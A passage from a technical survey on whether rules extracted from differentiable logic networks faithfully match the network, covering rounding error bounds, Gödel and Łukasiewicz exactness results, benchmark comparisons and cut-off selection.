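| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The soft unit behaves like OR, since rounding its outputs gives 0, 1, 1 and 1. Rounding its weights gives A, which is wrong whenever A is false and B is true. This happens because overlapping options have split the weight between them, leaving A with the largest single weight. Rüttgers and colleagues avoid this by giving the unit one weight for each row of the truth table, so that each output rounds separately. Evans and Grefenstette's weights on candidate clauses could have the same problem, with several near-duplicate clauses losing to a less useful one.

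Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, proves that the soft and rounded outputs of a single unit differ by at most the total weight on the losing operations times the largest difference between any operation's output and the winner's. Here that limit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which equals the error in the second row.

### When the rule must agree with the network

For a gated rule, all the errors shrink as the gates approach 0 and 1, so for a network of a given size, rounding can't change any answer once the gates are close enough. To find how close is enough, suppose every gate is within ε of 0 or 1, where ε is less than 0.5. The network has K clauses and N yes-or-no variables, and each variable gives two literals, itself and its negation. For any patient, exactly N of the 2N literals are false.

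Take a patient for whom the rule predicts flu. At least one kept clause is true, so all its kept literals are true. The N false literals must therefore be ones the clause has dropped, with gates of at most ε. Each multiplies the clause value by at least 1 − ε, while the true literals multiply it by 1. The clause gate is at least 1 − ε as well. Other clauses can only raise a soft OR, so

ŷ ≥ (1 − ε)^(N+1)

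Now take a patient for whom the rule predicts no flu. If the rule has dropped a clause, its clause gate is at most ε. If the rule has kept the clause, at least one of its kept literals is false, and that literal multiplies the clause value by at most ε. Either way the product w_k C_k is at most ε, so

ŷ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^K

The rule and the model therefore agree on every yes-or-no input if (1 − ε)^(N+1) and (1 − ε)^K are both greater than 0.5. Solving for ε gives the limits below. The last four rows use the sizes from Phua's experiments, where the model has eight clause slots.

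| Network | N | K | ε must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu example | 3 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 8 | 0.074 |
| Largest problems in training | 12 | 8 | 0.052 |
| Nursery applications | 27 | 8 | 0.024 |
| Adult census records | 105 | 8 | 0.0065 |

In all five rows, the number of variables determines how close the gates must be to 0 or 1. For the census records, every gate would have to be below 0.0065 or above 0.9935. This is hard to achieve with a sigmoid because its input has to be below −5 or above 5, where the slope of the curve is about a fortieth of its slope in the middle, so training changes the gate only slowly. Wang and colleagues dropped the sigmoid for a similar reason. They adjust the weights directly and clip them to the range from 0 to 1, which allows a weight to be exactly 0 or 1.

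No weaker limit on ε alone would be enough. If (1 − ε)^(N+1) is 0.5 or less, a network can fail to predict flu for a patient who satisfies its printed rule. This happens when the network has one kept clause with a clause gate of 1 − ε, leftover gates of ε on every literal that can be false when that clause is true, and clause gates of 0 elsewhere. Likewise, if (1 − ε)^K is less than 0.5, K true clauses with gates of ε can together make the network predict flu.

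The test is more useful with the actual gates than with one worst-case ε. The flu network from the first section fails the simple condition because its gate of 0.6 is 0.4 away from 1, and the limit is 0.16. But when clause 1 is true, only the leftover gate of 0.1 on "not vaccinated" can lower its value, so the clause contributes at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Clause 2 has a leftover gate of 0.2 on "cough" and contributes at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Both numbers are above 0.5, so the model predicts flu whenever the rule does.

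If the rule predicts no flu, each clause has at least one false literal among those it keeps. The weakest kept gate in clause 1 is 0.8, so the clause contributes at most 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The weakest in clause 2 is 0.6, so that clause contributes at most 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Together they give at most 1 − 0.82 × 0.72 = 0.41, so the model also predicts no flu. This proves that the rule is faithful without checking any patients, and the work grows only with the number of gates. A network that fails this test may still match its rule, because the worst cases for different clauses might not occur in the same patient.

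Both tests require yes-or-no inputs, so they don't cover a patient with an unknown value entered as 0.5. They also apply only to networks with one AND layer followed by one OR layer, and only to the thresholded rule before any tidying. Some tidying, such as removing a duplicate clause, is harmless, but other kinds change the rule. For example, if the program deletes one literal of a contradictory pair only from the printed version, the printed clause can become true for some patients.

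### What the different gaps measure

When rounding lowers a network's performance, the drop can have several causes. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) separates them by comparing average losses, where a higher loss means worse predictions. Suppose the best possible soft network for a task has an average loss of 0.10, and the best possible discrete network, in which every unit has settled on one operation, has a loss of 0.14. Training produces a soft network with a loss of 0.13, and rounding raises this to 0.19.

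| Gap | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training gap | trained soft network minus best soft network | 0.13 − 0.10 = 0.03 |
| Relaxation gap | best soft network minus best discrete network | 0.10 − 0.14 = −0.04 |
| Discretization gap | rounded network minus trained soft network | 0.19 − 0.13 = 0.06 |
| Discrete-optimality gap | rounded network minus best discrete network | 0.19 − 0.14 = 0.05 |

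The discrete-optimality gap is the sum of the other three. The relaxation gap can't be positive, because every discrete network is a soft network whose weights are all 0 or 1. The discretization gap can be positive or negative, because rounding sometimes improves the predictions.

Most research on rounding tries to reduce the discretization gap, but a gap of zero doesn't guarantee a good rule. If the trained network already had a loss of 0.19 and rounding didn't change it, the gap would be zero, but the rule's loss would still be 0.05 higher than that of the best available rule.

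Kim further divides the discretization gap, measured as lost accuracy, into a selection gap and a computation gap. The selection gap is the accuracy lost when each unit in the trained network is limited to one operation but still calculates with fractions. The computation gap is the additional accuracy lost when true-or-false operations replace the fractional formulas.

Individual errors in a gated rule can also come from either choosing an option or computing the result. In Bizzaro and Daniele's example, choosing the option by changing its gate from 0.6 to 1 is enough to raise the output from 0.42 to 0.7. If all gates are already exactly 1 and a clause joins two inputs of 0.7, the soft value is 0.49 but rounding the inputs gives 1, so the error comes entirely from computation.

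The computation gap is zero for yes-or-no inputs, because the fractional formulas then reproduce the ordinary truth tables. Kim calls the gap irreducible for other inputs, which is right if the formulas are fixed, but a designer could remove it by using the Gödel minimum instead.

### Near-certain gates and the best discrete network

Gerlach proved that confident gates do not guarantee a good rounded network, although many researchers treat them as a sign that a network is ready for rounding. Some soft networks have the lowest possible loss and gates arbitrarily close to certain, but their rounded versions are still worse than the best discrete network by a fixed amount.

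The proof constructs such a network. For example, if 64% of a clinic's patients have flu and nobody records any symptoms, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 0.64 for every patient. The network has 1,000 units, each with two candidate gates, "always 0" and "always 1", and its output is 0.64 times the sum of the units. If each unit has a weight of 0.001 on "always 1" and 0.999 on "always 0", the soft units sum to 1 and the network predicts 0.64.

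Every unit has 99.9% of its weight on 0, so rounding sets them all to 0 and the network predicts 0 for everyone. The average squared error rises from 0.2304 to 0.64, an increase of 0.4096. A discrete network with one unit at 1 and the other 999 at 0 would have predicted 0.64 without any increase in error. With a million units that each have one millionth of their weight on 1, rounding changes each unit far less, but the error still rises by 0.4096.

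Gerlach's construction is consistent with the sufficient condition for gated rules, which fixes the number of variables and clauses and then requires gates close enough to 0 and 1 for a network of that size. In the construction, the number of units grows as fast as the uncertainty in each one shrinks, so the total weight that rounding discards stays at 1. A gated rule can fail in the same way. If a patient satisfies 1,000 clauses with clause gates of 0.001, the soft output is 0.63, but the printed rule is empty. For that many clauses, the condition requires ε below about 0.0007.

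Trained networks needn't resemble the one in the proof, so Gerlach also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Gerlach rounded one gate at a time to its highest-weighted operation, left the others soft, and recorded the change in loss. Across the layers of two network designs, the rank correlation between this change and the gate's entropy, a measure of how evenly the gate spreads its weight over the options, ranged from 0.02 to 0.45. It would be 1 if rounding always did more harm to gates with higher entropy. A list of the least certain gates would therefore be a poor guide to which gates rounding harms most.

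### How much accuracy rounding costs

Much of the evidence on printed rules comes from the Multilayer Logical Perceptron (MLLP). Wang and colleagues built it by stacking layers of gated AND and OR units, using Payani and Fekri's formulas, and tested it with two layers of each kind. Thresholding the weights at 0.5 turns the MLLP into Concept Rule Sets, in which every unit is a plain AND or OR of units in the layer below.

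With ordinary training, rounding lowered the average F1 score on 12 public data sets from 84.40 out of 100 for the soft MLLP to 47.31 for the Concept Rule Sets extracted from it. (These scores average F1 over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.) The loss varied widely between data sets. On a data set of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the score fell from 100 to 34.40, about what a classifier gets by giving every mushroom the same answer. On one of nursery-school applications, it fell from 98.02 to 12.69, but on the wine data set it fell by only 0.32 points.

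Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to fractional weights, which stop the units from acting as ANDs and ORs. Random binarization prevents this by temporarily rounding some of the weights during training, and they found that deep models depended on it more than shallow ones did. That is consistent with how the units compute, because each layer passes its fractions on to the next. With random binarization, the Concept Rule Sets averaged 86.98.

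Bizzaro and Daniele later repeated the comparison on the same 12 data sets. Their MLLPs could also use random binarization, so the differences below remain despite a serious attempt to prevent the problem. The scores are averages over ten training runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Classes | Soft MLLP | Concept Rule Sets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
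| Bank marketing | 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | +0.06 |
| Banknote | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Blogger | 2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | −0.06 |
| Chess | 18 | 0.83 | 0.74 | −0.09 |
| Connect-4 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Letter recognition | 26 | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Magic04 (telescope data) | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Nursery | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
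| Wine | 3 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| Average | | 0.87 | 0.84 | −0.03 |

Rounding lowered the score by 0.03 on average, but the effect varied widely. The score fell on six data sets, rose on one and stayed the same to two decimals on five. It fell most on Chess, possibly because Chess has 18 classes and rounding destroys the ranking between them. In a soft network, a class with an output of 0.9 ranks above one with 0.6, but both outputs may become 1 after rounding. Concept Rule Sets then use whichever class comes first in the list. The number of classes can't explain every loss, because the score also fell by 0.05 on Adult and 0.06 on Blogger, which have only two classes each.

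The gain on bank marketing comes partly from unstable training. The standard deviation of the scores across the ten runs was 0.08 for the soft networks and 0.01 for the rules. Since the rules all scored about 0.75, rounding must have helped most in the runs where the soft network did badly. Gates left with small values can keep a soft network's output on the wrong side of the cut-off, and removing them corrects the answer.

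Results for logic gate networks differ just as much. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, report that rounding can reduce accuracy by 3%, and that on CIFAR-10 the largest gap during training grew with the number of layers. In a 12-layer network, about half of the units were still roughly as undecided after training as untrained units. Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025), in *LILogic Net*, found a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points by the end of training, although it had been much larger earlier.

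Part of the disagreement is probably due to when the gap was measured. Yousefi and colleagues generally stopped after 48 hours of computing, when their standard network was still improving. Kim tracked the selection gap on black-and-white images of handwritten digits and found that it can change quickly. At the highest temperature, the setting that spreads a unit's weight most evenly over the operations, the gap peaked at 24 percentage points and ended at 0.6. When the training program also added random noise to the weights, it peaked at 40 points and ended at 2.1. A soft network can do well by blending operations that would not work on their own, and rounding it at that stage makes it perform much worse. Later in training, most units settle on one operation and the gap nearly closes.

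Rounding the gates may cause a larger loss on other tasks even when the loss on yes-or-no data is small. Bizzaro and Daniele also trained logic gate networks on tic-tac-toe boards made of images, where another network supplies fractional inputs. Rounding caused a far larger loss on that task.

### Equal accuracy and different answers

All these comparisons measure how often the soft model and the rule are right. A reader who uses the rule to explain the model needs to know how often the two give the same answer, and equal accuracy doesn't establish that. In the clinic from the previous section, the soft model and the rule "fever" were both 90% accurate, yet they gave different answers for 20 of the 100 patients.

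When there are only two possible answers, the model and the rule disagree exactly where one is right and the other is wrong. The share of inputs on which they disagree is therefore at least the difference between their accuracies and at most the sum of their error rates. If both are 98% accurate, they can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 4% of inputs, and if both are 75% accurate, on anywhere from 0 to 50%. With more than two classes, they can also disagree when both are wrong.

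The unchanged scores in the 12-data-set comparison therefore limit disagreement between the MLLP and its rules more on some data sets than on others. On the mushroom data, both scores round to 1.00, so the two can differ on very few test examples. Both score 0.58 on Connect-4, where they could give different answers on a large share of the positions, and the F1 scores don't show whether they do.

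The studies of logic gate networks have the same limitation. Yousefi and colleagues define the discretization gap as the absolute difference between two accuracies. Kim also subtracts one accuracy from another, as do Fojcik and colleagues. Rounding can introduce about as many mistakes as it removes, so many answers can change even when the gap is below 0.1 points. Measuring fidelity would need no extra data, because anyone who has calculated both accuracies on the same test set can count the rows where the two lists of predictions differ.

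## Logics in which rounding is exact

Counting the rows on which a model and its rule differ measures fidelity on one test set. For some networks, a proof shows that the rule matches the model on every input. These include networks that use the Gödel versions of AND and OR, and networks that use the Łukasiewicz versions with whole-number weights.

### The Gödel rounding theorem

Suppose a formula is built from NOT, AND and OR, where NOT a is 1 − a, AND is the minimum and OR is the maximum. If its variables have values from 0 to 1, and none is exactly 0.5, rounding them and then evaluating the formula in ordinary logic always gives the same answer as evaluating it with the original values and then rounding the result. Daniele and van Krieken (2025) proved this in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, using a scale where positive numbers count as true and negative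 ones as false. Bizzaro and Daniele restate it for values between 0 and 1.

The proof is by induction on the formula, starting with single variables and adding one connective at a time. For a single variable, the two procedures are the same. Now suppose the theorem holds for two smaller formulas with values a and b, neither equal to 0.5.

- NOT: 1 − a is above 0.5 exactly when a is below it.
- AND: the minimum of a and b is above 0.5 exactly when both are.
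- OR: the maximum of a and b is above 0.5 exactly when at least one of them is.

These are the truth tables of ordinary logic, so the theorem also holds for the larger formula. The new value can't be 0.5 either, because the minimum and maximum each return one of their inputs, and 1 − a is 0.5 only if a is 0.5. The same step therefore works for formulas of any size.

The value 0.5 has to be excluded because it is its own negation. If a statement has the value 0.5, rounding up makes both it and its negation true, and rounding down makes both false. Only NOT causes this problem, since AND and OR would work under either convention. A trained gate almost never stops at exactly 0.5, but Phua's model enters unknown facts as 0.5, so a Gödel version of it would give every unknown fact the one value that the theorem excludes.

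The theorem covers gates as well as inputs because a gated network is itself a formula in which each gate is one more variable. With minimum and maximum, the gated formula from the first section becomes

C_k = min_j max(1 − z_kj, l_j)

ŷ = max_k min(w_k, C_k)

For the unvaccinated patient with a fever and no cough, clause 1 now has the value 0.2 and clause 2 has the value 0.8. The clause gates cap these values at 0.9 and 0.7, leaving 0.2 and 0.7. The output is therefore 0.7, and the model predicts flu, as the printed rule does.

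Small leftover gates can't accumulate in the Gödel version. Twelve leftover literal gates of 0.06 lower a true clause to 0.94 at worst, and any number of dropped clauses with gates of 0.3 can raise the output only to 0.3. Agreement is guaranteed as long as no gate is exactly 0.5, however many variables and layers the network has, whereas the product version needed every gate to be within 0.0065 of 0 or 1 to guarantee agreement on the census records.

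If AND and OR are computed with products, the NOT step of the proof still works but the AND and OR steps fail. The product AND turns two values of 0.7 into 0.49, and the product OR turns two values of 0.4 into 0.64. A product of two values is sure to exceed 0.5 if both are above about 0.71, and a product of ten values if all are above about 0.93. The Łukasiewicz AND also fails, since it turns two values of 0.7 into 0.4.

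### Learning by choosing between formulas

Bizzaro and Daniele used the theorem to build Logic of Hypotheses, a language for describing sets of candidate rules. It adds a choice operator to ordinary logic. The operator is written as a list in square brackets and stands for exactly one item on the list. For example,

[fever, chills] AND [cough, NOT vaccinated]

stands for four possible rules, and training has to pick one of them.

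To train with gradients, a program first replaces each choice with ordinary connectives and one gate per candidate. The choice [a, b] becomes (w_a AND a) OR (w_b AND b) in disjunctive form, or (NOT w_a OR a) AND (NOT w_b OR b) in conjunctive form. If one gate is 1 and the other is 0, both forms reduce to the candidate whose gate is 1.

Thresholding must therefore leave exactly one gate above 0.5. The program ensures this by storing an unrestricted number for each candidate, subtracting the mean of the two largest from all of them, and applying a sigmoid. Only the largest number is above that mean, so only its gate is above 0.5.

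| Candidate | Stored number | After recentring | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Cough | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Chills | −0.5 | −2.0 | 0.12 |

Recentring changes what happens when similar candidates split the weight. In the logic gate unit described earlier, "A" had a weight of 0.4 while "B" and "A OR B" had 0.3 each, so the soft unit behaved like OR and the rounded one like A. If the stored numbers are the logarithms of those weights, recentring gives gates of 0.54, 0.46 and 0.46. When A is false and B is true, the Gödel output is 0.46, which rounds to false, so the soft unit behaves like A even before rounding. The two units now agree, but if OR was the right operation, both are wrong.

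The gated clauses from the first section are a special case. A clause can be written as an AND over all the literals, with each literal replaced by a choice such as [cough, true], where picking "true" leaves cough out. The conjunctive form of this choice is max(1 − w, cough), the same expression as in the Gödel formula for C_k. The layers in Payani and Fekri's work and in the MLLP fit the same pattern, with products in place of minimum and maximum.

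For choices inside an AND, Bizzaro and Daniele recommend the conjunctive form. If a gate chooses between cough and "true", both options have the value 1 for a patient with a cough, so that patient gives no reason to prefer either. The conjunctive form then equals 1 whatever the gate's value w is, and the gate gets no training signal. The disjunctive form equals the larger of w and 1 − w, so training could move the gate for no reason.

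A designer who knows part of a rule can write that part without brackets, and training then does not change it. Bizzaro and Daniele tried this on 2,048 simulated cases of wildfire risk, in which the true rule was an AND of three smaller rules. In one version, the network had to find the three among 12 plausible but wrong variants. Performance improved as the researchers supplied more of the rule.

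### Why training stalls, and how noise helps

Minimum and maximum make training harder because each passes a gradient back to only one input. Daniele and van Krieken prove that a Gödel formula therefore has exactly one active path from its output to a variable, so each training example changes one variable at a time. In the flu network, the output of 0.7 for the unvaccinated patient comes from the clause gate of clause 2, and only that gate receives a gradient. In the product version, eight of the network's 14 gates receive a gradient for the same patient.

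Training can also repeat the same steps forever. Daniele and van Krieken illustrate this with the formula (A OR B) AND NOT B, which is true only if A is true and B is false. On their scale, NOT changes a number's sign. Suppose A starts at −1, B starts at 0.1 and each step moves a variable by 0.3. The formula's value is −0.1 and comes from NOT B, so training lowers B to −0.2. The value is now −0.2 and comes from B in "A OR B", so training raises B to 0.1 again. These two steps keep repeating and never change A, which has to change for the formula to become true.

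Their remedy, the Gödel trick, adds fresh random noise to every stored number at each training step. Eventually the noisy value of A exceeds that of B while both are negative, and the gradient then raises A. The theorem also holds for the noisy values, so the network corresponds to a definite logical formula at every step.

Bizzaro and Daniele draw the noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. If the noise has scale β, a candidate with the stored number z wins with a probability proportional to exp(z/β). With β = 1, the three candidates in the table above win 69%, 25% and 6% of the time. Candidates with lower stored numbers therefore still get tried during training, and those closest to the largest number get tried most often. After training, the program switches the noise off and prints the candidate with the largest stored number.

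Daniele and van Krieken tested the trick on satisfiability problems, in which a solver must find true-or-false values that meet every constraint. On one family of random problems, 0.9% of runs succeeded with plain Gödel logic and 2.9% with products. Adding noise to the Gödel version raised its success rate to 25.0% with a logistic distribution and 74.5% with a uniform one. The logistic result is more relevant to Logic of Hypotheses, because noise affects a choice between two candidates only through the difference between their noise values, and the difference between two Gumbel noises has a logistic distribution. On a benchmark called BMC, no version solved any problems, with or without noise.

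### Accuracy, and the problem of many classes

On the 12 data sets used to compare the MLLP with its rules, Logic of Hypotheses had an average F1 score of 0.85, against 0.89 for an ordinary neural network. The two were within 0.02 of each other on nine data sets. Most of the difference comes from Letter recognition (0.77 against 0.93), Chess (0.69 against 0.82) and Connect-4 (0.58 against 0.71).

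Chess and Letter recognition have the most classes, and Bizzaro and Daniele suggest that their way of handling many classes may not be the best. This can't explain the result on Connect-4, which has only three classes. The soft MLLP also scored 0.58 there, so the game may be hard for gated rule learners.

The MLLP's Concept Rule Sets did better on Chess and Letter recognition, even though rounding reduced their accuracy. An exact method avoids this loss, but its rules are accurate only if its network is.

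When a data set has more than two classes, the guarantee also may not extend to the network's final prediction. To make the network predict a single class, Bizzaro and Daniele recentre its outputs in the same way as the gates, so the prediction depends on which output is largest. Rounding removes that ranking, as it does with the Concept Rule Sets. If the outputs for two classes are 0.4 and 0.3, for example, the network predicts the first class, although the printed rules for both are false. The theorem guarantees only that each class's rule matches its output before recentring. The problem affects five of the 12 data sets.

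A rule that agrees with the network isn't necessarily the correct rule either. In the tic-tac-toe experiment with boards made of images, the correct rule has eight clauses, one for each winning line. The DNF version of Logic of Hypotheses had the best average score of the models tested, but it found the correct rule in only four of its 30 training runs.

### When a neuron is a connective

Łukasiewicz networks are exact because they restrict the weights. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights of −1, 0 or 1, adds a whole number called the bias, and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction using Łukasiewicz Logics* (Leandro, 2016) gives a test for when such a neuron is exactly a connective. If p inputs have a weight of 1 and n inputs have a weight of −1, and the latter are negated, the neuron is an AND when the bias is 1 − p and an OR when the bias is n.

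For example, a neuron that computes fever − vaccinated has p = 1 and n = 1. With a bias of 0, it gives 1 for an unvaccinated patient with a fever and 0 for everyone else, so it is "fever AND NOT vaccinated". With a bias of 1, it gives 0 only for a vaccinated patient without a fever, so it is "fever OR NOT vaccinated".

The test works because −x equals (1 − x) − 1, so we can replace each negative weight with a negated input and a correction of −1. If T is the sum of the truth values of all m literals, the neuron computes T − n + b, cut off at 0 and 1. The Łukasiewicz OR is T cut off at 1, so b must equal n for the neuron to compute it. The AND is T − (m − 1) cut off at 0, so b must equal n − m + 1, which is 1 − p.

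A neuron whose bias lies between these two values matches neither connective. On yes-or-no inputs, it outputs 1 exactly when at least k of its m literals are true, where k = 1 + n − b. In Leandro's example, adapted to flu, the neuron computes fever + cough − vaccinated with a bias of 0, so it outputs 1 when at least two of "fever", "cough" and "not vaccinated" are true.

Leandro's extraction method replaces a neuron like this with an approximation. It splits the neuron into a chain of two-input neurons in every permitted way, compares each result with the original, and keeps the closest. For the flu neuron there are three candidates:

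| Candidate | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| cough OR (fever AND NOT vaccinated) | true when only "cough" is true |
| NOT vaccinated AND (fever OR cough) | false for a vaccinated patient with fever and cough |
| cough AND (fever OR NOT vaccinated) | false for an unvaccinated patient with fever and no cough |

Each candidate is wrong for one of the eight kinds of patient, so the printed formula is no longer faithful. The neuron can be written exactly as a DNF with three clauses, one for each pair of literals. The extraction method does not find this formula because it never uses an input twice when splitting a neuron. For larger neurons, exact formulas get longer. "At least five of these ten" is a short phrase in English, but its DNF has 252 clauses.

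Even a neuron that passes the test is exact only if the reader evaluates the formula with Łukasiewicz connectives. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro's 2026 paper, prints this formula for heart disease:

disease = NOT (NOT high blood pressure AND NOT ST depression AND NOT blocked vessels) AND NOT (high heart rate AND NOT blocked vessels AND NOT asymptomatic)

ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise, "high heart rate" refers to the maximum reached, and "asymptomatic" means without chest pain. The measurements are scaled from 0 to 1. A patient might have chest pain, no blocked vessels, and values of 0.4 for blood pressure, 0.4 for ST depression and 0.2 for heart rate. Both brackets then equal 0.2, so the output is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the network predicts disease. A doctor who treats 0.4 as "no" would find every condition in the first bracket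 true and conclude that the patient is healthy.

### Getting to whole numbers

Gradient training produces fractional weights, so something has to push them towards −1, 0 and 1. Leandro's 2026 paper compares three strategies, all of which gradually pull the weights towards whole numbers near the end of training.

The Levenberg–Marquardt method uses an estimate of the error's curvature to take larger steps than ordinary gradient descent. Leandro combined it with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The neuron that adds them has two weights fixed at 1, so with a whole-number bias it can only be an AND, an OR or a constant. The other weights may not settle near whole numbers.

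Straight-through estimation keeps a fractional copy of each weight, but at every step it computes with the weight rounded to a whole number, using cut-offs of −1/3 and 1/3. It ignores the rounding when it calculates gradients, and applies them to the fractional copy.

The proximal strategy trains normally for the first 65% of the steps and then adds two penalties. One is proportional to |w| and pulls weights towards 0. The other is proportional to w²(1 − w²), which, for weights between −1 and 1, is zero only at −1, 0 and 1.

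The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs on six data sets. The last column counts the Levenberg–Marquardt runs that reached whole numbers. Runs with the other strategies always reached them.

| Data set | Levenberg–Marquardt | Straight-through | Proximal | Whole numbers reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 6 of 10 |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 9 of 10 |
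| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% | 57.2% | 63.2% | 0 of 10 |

No strategy was best on every data set, and the averages are all low. On MONK-2, always answering "no" is right in 67.1% of cases, the same as the proximal score. According to *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, the proximal networks gave every example the same answer on five of the six data sets. The 63.2% for Levenberg–Marquardt on breast cancer was measured on soft networks, because no run produced a formula.

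The heart disease formula did much better, with an accuracy of 85.0%. It came from a proximal run, but not one of the ten in the comparison, since those all scored 60.0%. The strategy can find a good formula, but the table is a better guide to what a typical run produces.

### An exact formula with a missing clause

The MONK-3 data make it possible to check an exactly extracted formula against the truth, because the generating rule is public. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991), in *The MONK's Problems*, describe 432 imaginary robots with six attributes, such as body shape and jacket colour. A robot belongs to the target class if

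(jacket is green AND robot holds a sword) OR (jacket is not blue AND body is not octagonal)

In the best-known run from Leandro's 2026 paper, a Levenberg–Marquardt network reached 97.2% accuracy. Every neuron matched a connective, and the extracted formula was

NOT (body_shape OR jacket_colour)

Each input to the network stands for one value of an attribute, but the printed formula doesn't show which value. If the values are "octagonal" and "blue", the formula means "body is not octagonal AND jacket is not blue". This is the second clause of the true rule, and the first is missing.

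The accuracy confirms this reading. Of the 36 robots with a green jacket and a sword, the second clause already covers the 24 whose bodies aren't octagonal. The formula gets only the other 12 wrong, so it classifies 420 of the 432 robots correctly, or 97.2%.

The missing clause explains all 12 errors. Leandro's paper instead attributes them to mislabelled robots and describes the formula as "correctly capturing the ground truth rule". But Thrun and colleagues mislabelled robots only in the training set, as the data repository OpenML also records. The test set contains all 432 robots with correct labels, so noise in the test labels can't explain the errors.

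The result also isn't new. In the 1991 comparison, a program called AQ17-FCLS found the same single clause with the same accuracy, while another, AQ14-NT, found both clauses and scored 100%. A learner could easily mistake the missing clause's training examples for noise. Six of the 122 training labels were wrong, and a rule that a third program, AQ17-HCI, learned for octagonal robots with swords covered only three examples.

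The formula is therefore faithful to the network but doesn't recover the rule exactly. For an octagonal robot with a green jacket and a sword, it correctly explains why the network answers "no", but the right answer is "yes".

### Does exactness limit what the network can express?

A critic could object that these networks match their rules only because they can't do anything that a rule can't. The networks are restricted in their scores and in what a network of a given size can represent. But with enough neurons, a Gödel or Łukasiewicz network can represent any DNF, and so any yes-or-no function of yes-or-no inputs.

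A Gödel network can't add up weak evidence. Five clauses with gates of 0.3 together give an output of 0.83 in the product version but only 0.3 in the Gödel version. A Gödel network that predicts flu from any five of ten weak signs needs a separate clause for each combination, unless extra layers compute the parts that combinations have in common. A Gödel network's scores are also coarse, because on yes-or-no inputs the output is always 0, 1, a gate or 1 minus a gate. The product version of the flu network gives 0.97 to an unvaccinated patient with a fever and a cough and 0.86 to a vaccinated one, while the Gödel version gives both 0.9. A Łukasiewicz network with whole-number weights and biases has no graded scores on yes-or-no inputs, since every neuron outputs 0 or 1.

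This is a serious drawback for a clinic that needs calibrated probabilities. For yes-or-no decisions, the objection is weaker because it applies to any faithful rule. If a product network makes richer decisions than a short printed rule can express, it must disagree with that rule on some patients, so the rule isn't faithful to it.

The low scores of the Łukasiewicz networks suggest a training problem more than limited expressiveness. The true rule for MONK-1 is a short DNF, which such a network could represent exactly, yet the best average was 60.0%. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* also includes a more direct test, with noise-free data and targets that were themselves Łukasiewicz formulas, which the network could express. The Levenberg–Marquardt method recovered one formula in five of ten runs and another, "x₁ AND (x₃ implies x₆)", in only one of ten.

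## Choosing the cut-off and repairing the rule

In a Gödel network, 0.5 is the right cut-off because the rounding theorem depends on it. In a product network it is only a convention, because the formula doesn't count a gate of 0.51 and ignore one of 0.49. The flu network from the first section shows what happens at other cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Printed rule, simplified | Kinds of patient on which it agrees with the soft model |
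|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | fever AND cough AND NOT vaccinated | 6 of 8 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | fever AND cough | 7 of 8 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | (fever AND cough) OR (fever AND NOT vaccinated) | 8 of 8 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | fever | 7 of 8 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | fever AND cough | 7 of 8 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | fever | 7 of 8 |
| 0.9 or more | empty | 5 of 8 |

Any cut-off from 0.2 up to 0.6 gives a faithful rule here, so 0.5 and 0.25 both work. For another network, the range might exclude 0.5, or there might be no such range. As the cut-off rises, the rule switches back and forth between "fever" and "fever AND cough" instead of getting steadily stricter, because dropping a literal makes a clause true for more patients, while dropping a clause makes the rule true for fewer.

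A cut-off of 0.5 would be a bad choice for some networks. In *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2022), training pushes the weights of the conditions in each rule to add up to 1. Three equally important conditions then have a weight of about 0.33 each, and a cut-off of 0.5 would delete all of them.

### Fitting the cut-off to data

The simplest alternative is to try many values. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, do this for neural DNF models, which have a layer of AND units followed by a layer of OR units. They threshold the trained network at several cut-offs and keep the one that scores best on validation data (examples held back from training). The search takes little computation because the rule changes only when the cut-off passes a weight. The flu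 network has eight nonzero gates and only seven ranges to try.

This kind of sweep selects for accuracy, which may conflict with fidelity. In the earlier clinic example, where clause 2 had a clause gate of 0.4, the sweep would pick the accurate two-clause rule over the faithful one. Someone who wants to explain the soft model should instead choose the cut-off at which the rule agrees with that model most often. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so the comparison can include any number of artificial patients. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) takes a similar approach with software agents that learn to act in games and mazes. It looks for a cut-off that preserves the agent's actions, or keeps the probabilities of those actions within a set limit.

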